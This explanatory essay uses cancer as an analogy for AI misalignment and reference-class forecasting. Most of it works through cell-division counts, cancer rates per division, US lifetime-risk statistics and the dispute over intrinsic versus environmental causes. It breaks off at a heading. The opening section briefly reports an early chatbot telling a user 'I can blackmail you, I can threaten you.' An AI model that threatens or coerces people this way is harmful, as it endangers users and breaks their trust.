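# The cancer rate as evidence about alignment: one failure in quadrillions of cell divisions, or two people in five

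## Why compare cancer with AI misalignment?

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the goals people intend. In cancer, some of the body's cells multiply without restraint and can invade other tissue. People who write about AI compare the two because an animal's body faces a broadly similar problem. Each of its vast number of cells can divide and die on its own, but the body survives only as long as nearly all of them work for the whole. Some of these writers cite the cancer rate as evidence that alignment can succeed on an enormous scale, and others as evidence that it eventually fails. They use different figures, which can both be true.

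### What alignment means

In AI, "alignment" has several definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a common one, which is ensuring that an AI's goals, values and behaviours are consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much research aims more narrowly to make the AI behave as intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For example, an early version of a leading chatbot sent one user the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", which nobody had intended.

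The parts of a larger system can also be called aligned when they act for the goals they are there to serve. A sales team that earns its bonus by selling goods below cost is misaligned with its firm. The biologists Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) write in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* that conflict arises within an organism when the interests of its cells are "misaligned", so that the cells are not all working towards the same goal. Using the word this way shifts attention from one AI to a collective, which is easy to miss. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers who disagree about alignment often disagree about what to align, not only about what to align it with.

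A bad outcome alone does not show misalignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the target must be set before the event, since otherwise "misalignment" could explain any failure. A body has no developer whose intentions could supply the target, so biologists use the survival and reproduction of the whole organism. Even a fatal disease is not necessarily misalignment. A heart attack can kill a person when a clot cuts off blood to the heart muscle, without any cell gaining from it. In cancer, a lineage of cells does gain for a time by doing things that harm the rest of the body.

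### Selection among cells and among bodies

Natural selection operates on any population whose members vary, pass on their variations, and survive or reproduce at different rates because of them. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) concludes that both organisms and the cells inside them meet these conditions. Selection therefore acts at both levels, and in cancer, selection among cells favours traits that selection among organisms opposes.

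A human body grows from one fertilised cell, so at the start all its cells carry the same genes. That explains why most of them can give up having descendants of their own. A gene that makes its bearer forgo reproduction for the sake of relatives can spread if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the reproduction the bearer gives up, *b* is the reproduction the relatives gain, and *r* is relatedness, the probability that a relative carries the same gene by descent. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gain has to be more than twice the cost. For genetically identical cells *r* is 1, and any gain larger than the cost is enough. Under that condition, as *Multicellularity in animals* explains, the interests of the cells coincide perfectly. A skin cell leaves no offspring, but the sperm or eggs carry the same genes.

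The coincidence does not last. Cells copy their DNA each time they divide, and the copying sometimes goes wrong. Suppose an error leaves one skin cell unresponsive to the signals that hold back division. Its descendants inherit the error and begin to outnumber their neighbours; if none died, thirty rounds of doubling would turn one cell into about a billion. Any later error that speeds up growth or prolongs survival spreads through the lineage in the same way. Selection among cells favours the lineages that divide faster, even if their growth will eventually kill the body.

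Cancer cells generally die with the body and do not pass to the next generation of organisms. As Laplane and colleagues point out, a cancer's success inside one body therefore has no influence on how susceptible later bodies are. Only selection among organisms shapes that susceptibility, and it favours bodies that survive and reproduce before cancer kills them. Over many generations, this selection has produced defences against cancer.

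Howe and colleagues describe two defences that lie in the way an animal develops. The first is that each generation starts from a single cell. If a selfish mutant became an egg, every cell in the resulting body would be a mutant, so there would be no cooperative cells to exploit and the body would do badly against its rivals. The second is that some animals set aside early the cells that will become sperm or eggs, which the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does after only four cell divisions. Mutations that arise later in the rest of the body are then not inherited. Across 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae, Howe and colleagues found that those with early separation tended to have more cell types, though this result came mainly from the animals. They could not tell whether reduced conflict between cells was the cause.

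Natural selection among bodies protects only weakly against cancer in old age, because a tumour at seventy-five has little or no effect on how many children a person has. Athena Aktipis, a psychologist at Arizona State University who studies cooperation, writes similarly in Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* that people descend from ancestors who "suppressed cancer long enough to reproduce", which is less protection than most patients would want.

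*Cancer and intercellular cooperation* questions whether the body provides the conditions for selection among its cells, and whether cells in a working organism could so easily go back to competing with one another. The evidence in Laplane and colleagues partly answers these doubts, since some mutations plainly do help cells outcompete others. But it also shows that mutations in known cancer genes do not inevitably produce a tumour. They have to occur in a suitable type of cell and in tissue that permits the growth, and non-malignant mutant cells sometimes outcompete malignant ones.

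### Cancer as a breakdown of cooperation

In *Cancer across the tree of life* (2015), Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues name five "foundations" of multicellular cooperation and treat cancer as cheating on them. By cheating they mean breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater an advantage in survival or reproduction. The cell does not need a plan, and they say explicitly that they do not mean an evolved strategy.

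Restrained growth is the most familiar of the five. Even in skin and gut, which constantly replace their cells, the cells that can divide are mainly stem cells (long-lived cells that renew themselves and supply the tissue with new ones) and their immediate descendants. This restraint can fail visibly in the saguaro cactus, where mutations at the plant's growing tip can make cells multiply too much, and the stem fans out into a broad crest. These crests often disrupt flowering and leave the cactus more vulnerable to disease.

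In programmed cell death, a cell destroys itself in response to signals that it is damaged, infected or no longer needed. This process shapes organs in the embryo and removes dangerous cells in the adult. In humans, much of this signalling goes through the gene TP53. Its protein, p53, can stop the cell from dividing, start DNA repair, and trigger the cell's death if repair is not enough. Several species of shellfish get a cancer of the blood cells that disables this safeguard. *Cancer across the tree of life* reports that the cancerous cells make too much of another protein, which holds p53 in the wrong part of the cell and inactivates it.

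Division of labour requires cells to specialise. The "fluffy" mutants of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* instead form a fast-growing mass of unspecialised threads that does not respond to growth inhibitors and tends to overrun neighbouring colonies.

Large bodies also depend on cells sharing resources, because cells deep inside rely on others for oxygen and food. Tumours can take more than their share by releasing signals that make new blood vessels grow. In earthworms, biologists have found muscle tumours that had a dense supply of vessels and had pushed into the surrounding muscle fibres.

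The last of the five is care of the shared environment. Healthy cells maintain the extracellular matrix, a mesh of proteins that supports the tissue. Cancer cells release enzymes that break the mesh down, which clears the way for them to invade.

Ten years later, Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, proposed a sixth foundation, staying close together, which breaks down in metastasis, the spread of a cancer to distant parts of the body. They also noted that staying close has a drawback, because the cells of a tissue can't move away from a cheater as free-living cells can. A body therefore needs some way to detect and remove cheating cells where they are, such as the immune system.

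They count at least ten independent origins of complex multicellular life and report cancer, or something resembling it, in all of those lineages. If they are right, the problem comes from building a body out of dividing cells and isn't peculiar to humans. However, the evidence is stronger for some lineages than for others. The 2015 survey counted abnormal, disorganised growth as cancer-like even where no cell had invaded other tissue, and nobody had reported invasion in mushrooms and their relatives. Nor had anyone described a cancer-like growth in sea lettuce or its close relatives, perhaps because few people had looked. The term "malignancy" is narrower and covers only cancer proper, in which cells multiply without restraint and can invade other tissue.

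### The body as a reference class

It is hard to estimate how difficult AI alignment will be because we have no record of earlier societies that built machines more capable than themselves, or of how many kept those machines aligned. Forecasters who lack direct precedents look for a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate how a new case will turn out. For example, an insurer prices a new driver's policy using the accident records of other drivers of the same age.

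Much depends on which cases are included in the reference class. A forum commenter with the username "random developer" considers raising children and training dogs, which both produce roughly the intended behaviour but sometimes fail, and then concludes that the "relevant model here is cancer."

The body has merits as a comparison because few other collectives have so many semi-independent parts that mostly serve the whole, and because doctors have long kept records of cancer, one of the ways those parts stop serving it. In an interview about her book *The Cheating Cell* (Arizona State University, 2020), Aktipis describes a person as a cooperative society of about 30 trillion cells. Each cell responds to its own surroundings, and many can still divide.

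AI researchers have also started to use the comparison. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats cancer as a constant risk for any system whose parts have their own abilities and goals. It argues that robots don't currently get cancer because engineers mostly build them from parts with very little autonomy, though that could change. By this reasoning, the body is more like a large population of AI agents, each pursuing tasks independently, than a single program. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws principles of defence from the immune system, such as combining several different mechanisms, but accepts that the analogy has inherent limits.

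Borrowing a failure rate from biology requires a closer analogy than borrowing a design principle. Engineers can build a defence modelled on the immune system and test whether it works on an AI. They cannot test a failure rate before the systems in question exist, so an estimate based on cells is only as good as the likeness between cells and AI systems. Writers also disagree about which biological evidence to use. The commenter emphasises that safeguards against cancer wear out with age, whereas the forum post *superintelligence is cancer* emphasises that living things still consist overwhelmingly of normal cells.

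Both optimists and pessimists about AI alignment can cite cancer rates. A human body makes about ten quadrillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and very few of them lead to cancer. Yet about 39 percent of Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point in their lives. Both figures reflect the same cells and defences, so anyone using them to judge how hard alignment is must first decide whether to count each cell division or each lifetime as a trial.

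## How many cell divisions does one cancer take?

Nobody can count the cell divisions in a living person, so the figure of ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) is an estimate. Dividing the number of cancers by the number of divisions gives the rate per division. That rate depends far more on which divisions are counted than on which cancers are included.

### Where the ten quadrillion comes from

The estimate goes back at least to 1975, when the molecular biologist John Cairns worked it out from figures for the rat. BioNumbers' *Number of epithelial cell divisions in small intestine during lifetime*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological quantities, quotes his reasoning. Over its life, a rat produces and discards about 10¹³ cells from the lining of its small intestine, and almost as many from its other epithelia, the sheets of cells that cover the body and line its organs. Cairns assumed that a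 human lives ten times as long and is a hundred times as large, and multiplying 10¹³ by a thousand gives 10¹⁶.

This assumes that a gram of human tissue replaces its cells about as fast as a gram of rat tissue. Cairns needed only a rough estimate, since he wanted to know how a body could survive so many cell divisions when each gene mutates in about one per million.

Later textbooks give the same number. It appears in the 1994 edition of *Molecular Biology of the Cell*, quoted in BioNumbers' *Number of cell divisions in a lifetime*, and in the next edition, by Alberts, Johnson and Lewis (2002). The cancer biologist Robert Weinberg also uses it in his 2014 textbook, according to BioNumbers' *Number of cell divisions in an average human lifespan*. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because textbook writers may take numbers from one another. For a mouse's lifetime, Alberts and colleagues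 give 10¹² divisions, ten times Weinberg's figure of 10¹¹.

Measurements of how fast the body replaces its cells provide a better check. Each division adds one cell, so an adult with a steady cell count needs one division for every cell that dies. *The Distribution of Cellular Turnover in the Human Body* (2021), from the University of Virginia School of Medicine, reports that Ron Sender and Ron Milo of the Weizmann Institute reviewed earlier measurements and estimated that about 330 billion of the body's 30 trillion cells turn over every day. Over 80 years that comes to 9.6 quadrillion divisions. Growing the body adds only about 30 trillion more, or 0.3 percent.

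Most of this turnover is in the blood. Red blood cells account for 65 percent of it and neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, for another 18 percent, according to *The “telomereless” erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis*, which draws on Sender and Milo. The red cell share can be checked with *The Red Blood Cell–Liver Axis*, which starts from five litres of blood, five trillion red cells per litre and a 120-day lifespan. That gives about 200 billion new red cells a day, close to 65 percent of 330 billion.

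Cairns's total is therefore still about right, but partly by luck. He believed that most cell division took place in epithelia. In the newer count, all cells other than red cells and neutrophils account for only 17 percent of the turnover, or about 1.6 quadrillion divisions in 80 years. He seems to have overestimated cell division in the epithelia and left out the blood, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

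### From divisions to a rate

With *N* for the exposure, here the number of divisions in a lifetime, the simplest estimate is

rate per division = lifetime risk / *N* = 0.39 / 10¹⁶

or one cancer in about 26 quadrillion divisions. This counts each person with cancer once, although some people get more than one. If cancers struck independently and everyone ran the same risk, an average of 0.49 cancers per person would leave 61 percent of people with none, and the rate would be one in 20 quadrillion. Since *N* itself is a round number, "one in 20 to 30 quadrillion" is about as exact as the figure can be.

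In his foreword to James DeGregori's *Adaptive Oncogenesis* (2018), a book on how cancers evolve inside the body, Weinberg puts the rate of lethal cancers at "one in almost 10¹⁷" cell divisions. He starts from 10¹⁶ divisions in a lifetime and the observation that cancer kills about 20 percent of people. Those two numbers give one lethal cancer in 5 × 10¹⁶ divisions. Weinberg's figure is right to the nearest power of ten, which may be all he intended, but anyone who quotes it as a measurement understates the rate by about half.

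### Which divisions can start a cancer

Strictly, the rate per division is the number of cancers divided by the number of divisions in which they could have begun. Most of the 10¹⁶ divisions do not count. A mature red blood cell has no nucleus, so it cannot divide, and it dies within about four months. Cells lining the gut typically live less than a week, as the journalist Mark Fischetti reports in Scientific American. A mutation that arises in the last division before either kind of cell matures usually disappears when the cell dies. Fat and muscle cells last for years or decades, so they contribute few divisions.

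According to *Mathematical models of tissue stem and transit target cell divisions*, Cairns suggested that constantly renewing tissues may have less cancer than their total number of cell divisions implies, because they separate a few long-lived stem cells from many short-lived descendants. He also suggested, more speculatively, that when a stem cell divides, it keeps the older DNA strands and passes the newly copied ones, with their new errors, to the daughter cell that will soon die.

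In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins University compared cancer risk with stem-cell divisions alone. They searched the literature for estimates of how many stem cells each tissue has and how often these divide. They then calculated each tissue's total stem-cell divisions over an 80-year lifetime and compared it with the tissue's lifetime cancer risk in American data, according to BioNumbers' *Lifetime cancer incidence and parameters related to the normal stem cells*. The rows below come from arq5x's 2015 transcription of their data, *Vogelstein Table S1*.

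| Cancer | Stem cells in the tissue | Stem-cell divisions in 80 years | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone cancer of the pelvis | 450,000 | 3.2 million | 0.003% |
| Thyroid (the commoner types) | 65 million | 560 million | 1.0% |
| Lung, in nonsmokers | 1.2 billion | 9.3 billion | 0.45% |
| Small intestine | 100 million | 290 billion | 0.07% |
| Colon and rectum | 200 million | 1.2 trillion | 4.8% |
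| Basal-cell skin cancer | 5.8 billion | 3.6 trillion | 30% |

Across all 31 entries in the full table, the rank correlation between divisions and risk was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the tissues in the same order. Tomasetti and Vogelstein calculated that stem-cell divisions explain about 65 percent of the differences in risk between tissues, with a confidence interval from 39 to 81 percent. Kokko and Hochberg (2015), in *Towards cancer-aware life-history modelling*, point out that risk levels off in the tissues with the most divisions, so it is not simply proportional to divisions. Researchers also dispute how much cancer the correlation shows to be unavoidable, but that dispute is about causes and does not change the colon's division count.

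The cancer rate per division depends greatly on which divisions are counted, as the colon shows. Its 200 million stem cells each divide about 73 times a year, or 5,840 times in 80 years, for a total of about 1.2 trillion divisions. The lifetime risk of colon cancer is 4.8 percent, which works out to one cancer in 24 trillion stem-cell divisions, a rate about a thousand times higher than one in 26 quadrillion.

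About a hundredfold of this difference comes from leaving out the colon's own short-lived cells. The table lists 30 billion cells in total for the tissue. If each lasted a week, replacing them would take about 125 trillion divisions in 80 years, and the rate would be one cancer in 2.6 quadrillion divisions. The other factor of ten arises because the whole-body count includes blood, which accounts for most of the divisions but not most of the cancers. The two leukaemias in the table have a combined lifetime risk below 1 percent.

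The divisions in the table add up to about 6.6 trillion, counting each set of stem cells once, which is less than a thousandth of 10¹⁶. The true total for the body must be somewhat higher, since the table has no entry for breast or prostate.

Stem-cell counts are less certain than blood counts. The lining of the colon consists of about 15 million small pits called crypts, each with a few stem cells near its base. In *A simple algebraic cancer equation*, Calabrese and Shibata (2010) approximated the pattern of colorectal cancer by age with either 8 or 40 stem cells per crypt, depending on how many mutations they assumed a cancer needs. They assumed each stem cell divides once every four days. If the risk stays at 4.8 percent, their two versions imply one cancer in 18 trillion or 91 trillion stem-cell divisions. The colon figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of several, but it differs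 from the whole-body figure by far more.

It is still reasonable to count every division. If Cairns was right, the body protects itself against cancer partly by confining most divisions to cells that soon die, and counting only stem cell divisions leaves out the effect of that protection. The whole-body figure is then a fair measure of how much cell division a person goes through for each cancer, though a poor one of how reliably a cell divides, because most of the divisions counted could have gone wrong without consequence.

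### Several changes in one lineage

Cell division is much less accurate than either cancer rate suggests. Alberts and colleagues put the spontaneous mutation rate at about one in a million per gene per division. At that rate, each gene mutates about ten billion times over the body's 10¹⁶ divisions, and more than a million times in the colon's stem cells alone. To Alberts and colleagues, the puzzle seems to be why cancer occurs so infrequently.

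A cancer takes so many cell divisions mainly because it typically needs several driver mutations (genetic changes that help a cell lineage outgrow its neighbours), which have to accumulate along a single line of descent. Mice engineered to carry just one such mutation typically develop mild growth abnormalities and sometimes scattered benign tumours, but the vast majority of their cells do not become cancerous.

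The ages at which people get cancer also suggest that it usually takes several mutations. The incidence of most types rises steeply with age. If one mutation with a fixed yearly probability were enough, a person of seventy would be no more likely to develop cancer in the coming year than a person of thirty. Early researchers inferred from the steepness of the rise that a fatal cancer takes six or seven successive mutations. However, *A mathematical model for cancer risk and accumulation of mutations* notes that tumours vary and can have fewer than seven, and that a single mutation could explain the risk of one leukaemia.

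Tomasetti and Vogelstein's table has separate entries for people with familial adenomatous polyposis, who inherit a mutation in the APC gene and so start life with one of the changes already present in every cell. The table assigns them the same number of colon stem-cell divisions as everyone else, but a lifetime risk of 100 percent instead of 4.8 percent. Their cancer rate per division is therefore about twenty times higher.

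Calabrese and Shibata's equation shows how the changes add up. Let *u* be the probability that one division produces a particular change, *d* the number of divisions a stem-cell lineage has been through, *k* the number of changes a cancer needs and *n* the number of lineages. The probability that a lineage has acquired one particular change is 1 − (1 − *u*)ᵈ. Raising this to the power *k* gives the probability that the lineage has acquired all of them. The probability that at least one of the *n* lineages has done so is

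*p* = 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − *u*)ᵈ)ᵏ)ⁿ

If *u* is one in a million and a cancer needs six changes, the chance that a single division of a healthy cell produces all six is 10⁻³⁶. The rates of one in 26 quadrillion and one in 24 trillion are much higher because they are averages over lineages that have been accumulating changes for decades, so neither is the chance that a given division causes a cancer.

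In one of their settings, Calabrese and Shibata suppose that each of the six changes can occur in any of three genes, which raises *u* to three in a million, and that the colon has 120 million stem-cell lineages. By the age of 80, each lineage has divided about 7,300 times and has roughly a one in ten billion chance of having all six changes. The chance that at least one lineage has all six is about 1.2 percent. This is a quarter of the 4.8 percent in the table, so the model is only a rough guide to the size of the risk.

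The same settings give a risk of only 0.02 percent by the age of 40, when half of the divisions have taken place. Between 40 and 80, the average cancer rate per division is about sixty times what it was before, even though the model keeps the chance of a mutation at each division constant. The rate rises because more of the lineages are only one or two changes away from cancer.

Doctors can see some of the intermediate stages in the cervix. Screening often finds patches of mildly abnormal cells there. Alberts and colleagues report that most of these patches disappear without treatment, while about 10 percent may progress to a more serious abnormality. At least 30 to 40 percent of the serious ones become invasive cancer if untreated. A cancer rate doesn't count the patches that disappear or stop growing.

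The equation also assumes that a mutant lineage gains no advantage until its last change is in place. In his foreword, Weinberg describes a more dangerous sequence, in which an early mutation lets a lineage grow to perhaps millions of cells. At one mutation per gene in a million divisions, a lineage of that size is more likely than not to produce a mutation in any given gene the next time all its cells divide. In DeGregori's theory, such mutants have little opportunity to spread in well-maintained young tissue, but tissue damaged by age or smoking can favour them. The same mutation might therefore cause no harm at twenty but lead to a cancer at seventy.

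## What does a lifetime risk of forty percent count?

The second figure counts people instead of cell divisions. According to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*, about 39 of every 100 Americans will develop cancer during their lifetime (39.2 percent of men and 38.7 percent of women). This figure is based on much better data than the estimate of ten quadrillion cell divisions, but it depends on more than how well the body controls its cells.

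### How the 39 percent is computed

The American Cancer Society, a charity that compiles national cancer statistics, calculated this figure from recent diagnoses rather than by following a generation of Americans from birth to death. It used software from the National Cancer Institute and the cases that 21 cancer registries recorded in 2019, 2021 and 2022. It excluded 2020, when health care closures early in the pandemic left 9 to 10 percent of the expected cases unrecorded.

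Such a calculation in effect follows an imaginary group of newborns through life. At each age, it applies the current rate of first diagnoses to those still alive and free of cancer, and removes those who die of other causes. The result is the risk for someone who spends a whole life under the rates of about 2021, which no real person will do. It also averages over smokers and nonsmokers, and over people with and without an inherited risk.

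The figure leaves out two common skin cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma. Both are malignant, though rarely fatal. Tomasetti and Vogelstein's table lists a lifetime risk of 30 percent for basal cell carcinoma alone. If people got it independently of other cancers, including it would raise the share of people who get at least one cancer from 39 to about 57 percent.

The Society also leaves out in situ cancers, except those of the bladder. An in situ cancer is still confined to the layer of cells where it began. The Society expects doctors to find 122,680 in situ melanomas in 2026, compared with 112,000 invasive ones, and 60,730 in situ cancers of the milk ducts in women. Adding these in situ cases would increase the year's 2.1 million counted cases by almost 9 percent.

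### Age and other causes of death

Of Americans diagnosed with cancer, 88 percent are 50 or older and 59 percent are 65 or older. The Society breaks the risk down by age as follows. Each percentage applies to people who are free of cancer when they enter that age band.

| | Birth to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 to 84 | 85 and older | Birth to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.4% | 11.3% | 31.4% | 18.6% | 39.2% |
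| Women | 6.0% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 14.1% | 38.7% |

Only one man in 29 and one woman in 17 develops cancer before the age of 50. The risk is higher for women largely because of breast cancer, which accounts for 2.2 percentage points of their 6 percent. Most of the lifetime risk comes later, when natural selection does little to protect against cancer.

The four bands for men add up to 64.7 percent, far more than the lifetime risk, because many men die before they reach the later bands. Suppose instead that every man who had avoided cancer lived to enter the next band. His chance of avoiding it in all four would be

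0.966 × 0.887 × 0.686 × 0.814 = 0.48

which gives a lifetime risk of 52 percent instead of 39. The same calculation for women gives 45 percent. Both results are still too low for a world without other deaths, since some people die of other things partway through a band, before a cancer has had time to appear.

The lifetime risk therefore rises when fewer people die of other causes, even if the cancer rate at each age stays the same. If ten more men in every hundred reached 85 without cancer, cancers diagnosed after that age would add almost two percentage points to men's lifetime risk. A cure for heart disease, for example, would raise the lifetime risk of cancer without making anyone's cells less reliable.

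### Diagnosis and death

About 17 percent of Americans die of cancer. The American Cancer Society's *Lifetime Probability of Developing (2019, 2021-2022) or Dying (2021-2023) from Cancer, US* (2026) gives 17.7 percent for men and 16.4 percent for women. Fewer than half of the people who develop a counted cancer therefore die of one, though the proportion varies greatly by type of cancer.

| Cancer | Lifetime risk of developing it | Lifetime risk of dying of it |
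|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, women | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Prostate | 12.9% | 2.2% |
| Breast, women | 13.0% | 2.4% |
| Colon and rectum, men | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Lung, men | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Pancreas, men | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Five-year relative survival for all cancers combined has reached 70 percent, up from 49 percent in the mid-1970s. This means that patients were 70 percent as likely to be alive five years after diagnosis as people of the same age, race and sex in the general population. Even for patients whose cancer had already spread to distant parts of the body, the figure has about doubled since the mid-1990s, to 35 percent, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026).

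Earlier diagnosis accounts for part of this gain, and it can lengthen the time from diagnosis to death without delaying death. The Society therefore prefers the death rate as a measure of progress. By 2023 the age-adjusted death rate had fallen 34 percent from its 1991 peak, which the Society attributes to less smoking, better treatment and earlier detection.

Medicine affects both figures, so neither measures the body's defences alone. A surgeon who removes a tumour in time prevents a death from cancer, but the body had already failed to stop the tumour. Screening can lower or raise the number of diagnoses. Doctors prevent many cancers of the colon and cervix by removing abnormal growths before they become malignant, and the 39 percent does not include those growths. But mammography also finds some breast cancers that would never have harmed the woman.

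### Mutant cells in healthy tissue

Cells with driver mutations begin to outgrow their neighbours long before a cancer is diagnosed. *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations in normal human skin* (Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues, 2015) describes a search for such cells in eyelid skin removed from four people aged 55 to 73 to correct drooping lids. The skin looked normal, even under the microscope. The researchers took 234 samples, none larger than five square millimetres, and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each. They could detect a mutation carried by as few as 1 percent of the cells in a sample.

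The researchers estimated how many of the mutations were drivers by comparing mutations that alter a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged. If neither kind affected a cell's growth, the two would appear in a predictable ratio. An excess of protein-altering mutations in a gene shows that cells with those mutations have outgrown others, and the size of the excess gives the number of drivers. By this method, between 18 and 32 percent of the skin cells carried a driver mutation, and each square centimetre of skin contained about 140 driver mutations.

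Eyelids get a lot of sun, and ultraviolet light had caused most of the mutations. But *Selection of oncogenic mutant clones in normal human skin varies with body site* (2020) reports that mutations in two of the same genes were also about as common in normal skin from the forearm, trunk and leg as in basal cell and squamous cell cancers.

*Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) examined the lining of the oesophagus in nine organ donors aged 20 to 75, none of whom had a known disease of the oesophagus. The oesophagus gets no sun, and the cells of middle-aged donors had only about a tenth as many mutations as sun-exposed skin, but driver mutations were more common. In the middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80 percent of the cells had a mutation in a gene called NOTCH1, and 2 to 37 percent had one in TP53, the gene for the protective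 protein p53. From about 17 square centimetres of tissue, the researchers estimated 3,915 driver mutations, comparable to the number others had found by sequencing more than 1,000 cancers.

Very few of these clones become cancers. According to the American Cancer Society, 0.7 percent of American men and 0.2 percent of women ever develop cancer of the oesophagus.

Some driver mutations may not be steps towards cancer. About 10 percent of squamous cancers of the oesophagus have a NOTCH1 mutation, but in most of the older donors a much larger share of normal oesophageal cells had one. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium but impair tumor growth* reports that these mutations help a clone spread through healthy tissue but hinder a tumour. TP53, by contrast, is mutated in more than 90 percent of these cancers but only a minority of normal cells. In the skin,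 the 2015 study found mutations typical of seborrhoeic keratoses, growths that never become malignant and are about fifteen times as common as skin cancers.

A small tumour that causes no symptoms can be an intermediate stage between a mutant clone and a diagnosed cancer. Doctors find some of these tumours by screening, and pathologists find others only at autopsy, in people who died of something else. Greaves (2015), in *Evolutionary Determinants of Cancer*, thinks it very likely that everyone accumulates mutant clones and "covert, incipient cancers" with age, most of which never become fully malignant. This is his judgement, not a measured rate. A rate measured at autopsy would depend on how thoroughly the pathologist searched each organ.

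The definition of failure affects the rate for people as much as the choice of which divisions to count affects the rate for cells. All nine oesophagus donors had clones with NOTCH1 mutations, including the three under 40, in whom the clones covered 1 to 6 percent of the lining. If failure means having a detectable clone with a driver mutation, probably everyone fails, most of them well before old age. If it means being diagnosed with an invasive cancer, 39 percent of people fail, and if it means dying of cancer, 17 percent do.

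### Copying errors and external causes

Even with an agreed definition, some failures have causes outside the body, and researchers have argued since 2015 about how many. That year, Tomasetti and Vogelstein interpreted their correlation between stem-cell divisions and cancer risk as a sign that random copying errors explain much of the difference in risk between tissues. Science News' *Random mutations play large role in cancer, study finds* reports that the paper was controversial because people took it to mean that most cancers were "bad luck".

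Wu, Powers and colleagues (2016), in *Substantial contribution of extrinsic risk factors to cancer development*, objected that the correlation cannot show how many cancers come from copying errors. They imagined a burst of radiation that quadrupled everyone's risk of every cancer. Copying errors would then explain at most a quarter of the risk, but the correlation would still be 0.81, because multiplying every tissue's risk by four leaves the ratios between tissues unchanged. The objection is sound and applies to any correlation of this kind, however strong.

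Wu and colleagues' own estimate is less well supported, because it assumes that tissues with the same number of divisions have the same risk from copying errors. They drew a line through the tissues with the lowest cancer risk for their number of divisions and attributed any risk above the line to other causes. For example, the colon has about four times as many stem-cell divisions as the small intestine but about seventy times the cancer risk. By this method, more than 97 percent of the colon's risk comes from something other than copying errors. The share attributed to other causes exceeded 90 percent for most cancers, and it hardly changed when they counted all cell divisions, not just stem-cell divisions.

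Wu and colleagues also modelled the risk from copying errors directly, assuming that each driver gene mutates about once in 100 million divisions. If one mutation were enough to cause cancer, almost everyone would get almost every type. If three were needed, copying errors alone would produce a risk well below their line for nearly all types. From these approaches together, they concluded that random copying errors contribute less than about 10 to 30 percent of the lifetime risk of many common cancers.

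Noble, Kaltz and colleagues (2016), in *Overestimating the Role of Environment in Cancers*, replied that the method ignores differences between types of tissue. It attributes nearly all the risk to external causes even for bone and brain cancers, which have no known link to lifestyle. Wu and colleagues had considered that some tissues might repair their DNA better than others, but argued that without data this could raise or lower the estimate. That does not fully answer the objection, because Wu and colleagues drew their line through the tissues with the lowest risk, which could simply be the best protected.

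The method also attributes more than 99.9 percent of the colon cancer risk in familial adenomatous polyposis to factors other than copying errors. That is true, but the main factor is the inherited mutation, not the environment. Wu, Zhu and colleagues returned to the subject in *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* (2018) and used the broader term "non-intrinsic".

Better evidence for external causes comes from differences between places. Wu and colleagues cite figures showing that breast cancer is almost five times as common in Western Europe as in Eastern Asia, and that prostate cancer is almost 25 times as common in Australia and New Zealand as in South-Central Asia. Some of the gap in prostate cancer may come from differences in how often doctors test for it. But people who move from a country with low rates to one with high rates soon acquire the higher risk, although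 their inherited genes have not changed. Rates also differ within the United States. After adjustment for age, men in Kentucky get cancer at a rate 43 percent higher than men in New Mexico, and get lung cancer at more than three times the rate of men in Utah.

In *Stem cell divisions, somatic mutations, cancer etiology, and cancer prevention* (2017), Tomasetti, Li and Vogelstein compared 17 types of cancer in 69 countries and found a median correlation of 0.80 between stem-cell divisions and cancer incidence. The similar results across such different environments suggest that the environment has little effect on which tissues get the most cancer. By the radiation argument, though, they still do not show how much cancer comes from copying errors.

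The 2017 paper also attributed 66 percent of the mutations in United Kingdom cancers to copying errors, 29 percent to the environment and 5 percent to heredity, according to BioNumbers' *Fraction of mutations in cancers occurring in the UK attributed to different sources*. The same entry lists 42 percent of these cancers as preventable.

The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of mutations and the other is a share of cases. Suppose every case of some cancer needed three mutations, two from copying errors and one from tobacco smoke. Copying errors would account for two thirds of the mutations, but none of the cases would occur without smoke. So most mutations can come from copying errors even if many cancers would not occur without an external cause.

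Most of the mutations found in the oesophagus study came from processes inside the cell, which supports Tomasetti and Vogelstein on the source of mutations. The two heavy smokers among the nine donors appeared to have more mutations than expected for their age, but the sample is too small to establish the effect of smoking.

Twin studies do not settle the dispute either, because they generally count whatever genes do not explain as environment, which puts random copying errors in the same category as smoking. *Cancer prevention*, a review, cites a study of 44,788 pairs of twins in Sweden, Denmark and Finland that attributed roughly 20 to 40 percent of the causes of cancer to heritable factors and 60 to 80 percent to environmental ones.

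### How much of the risk belongs to the body

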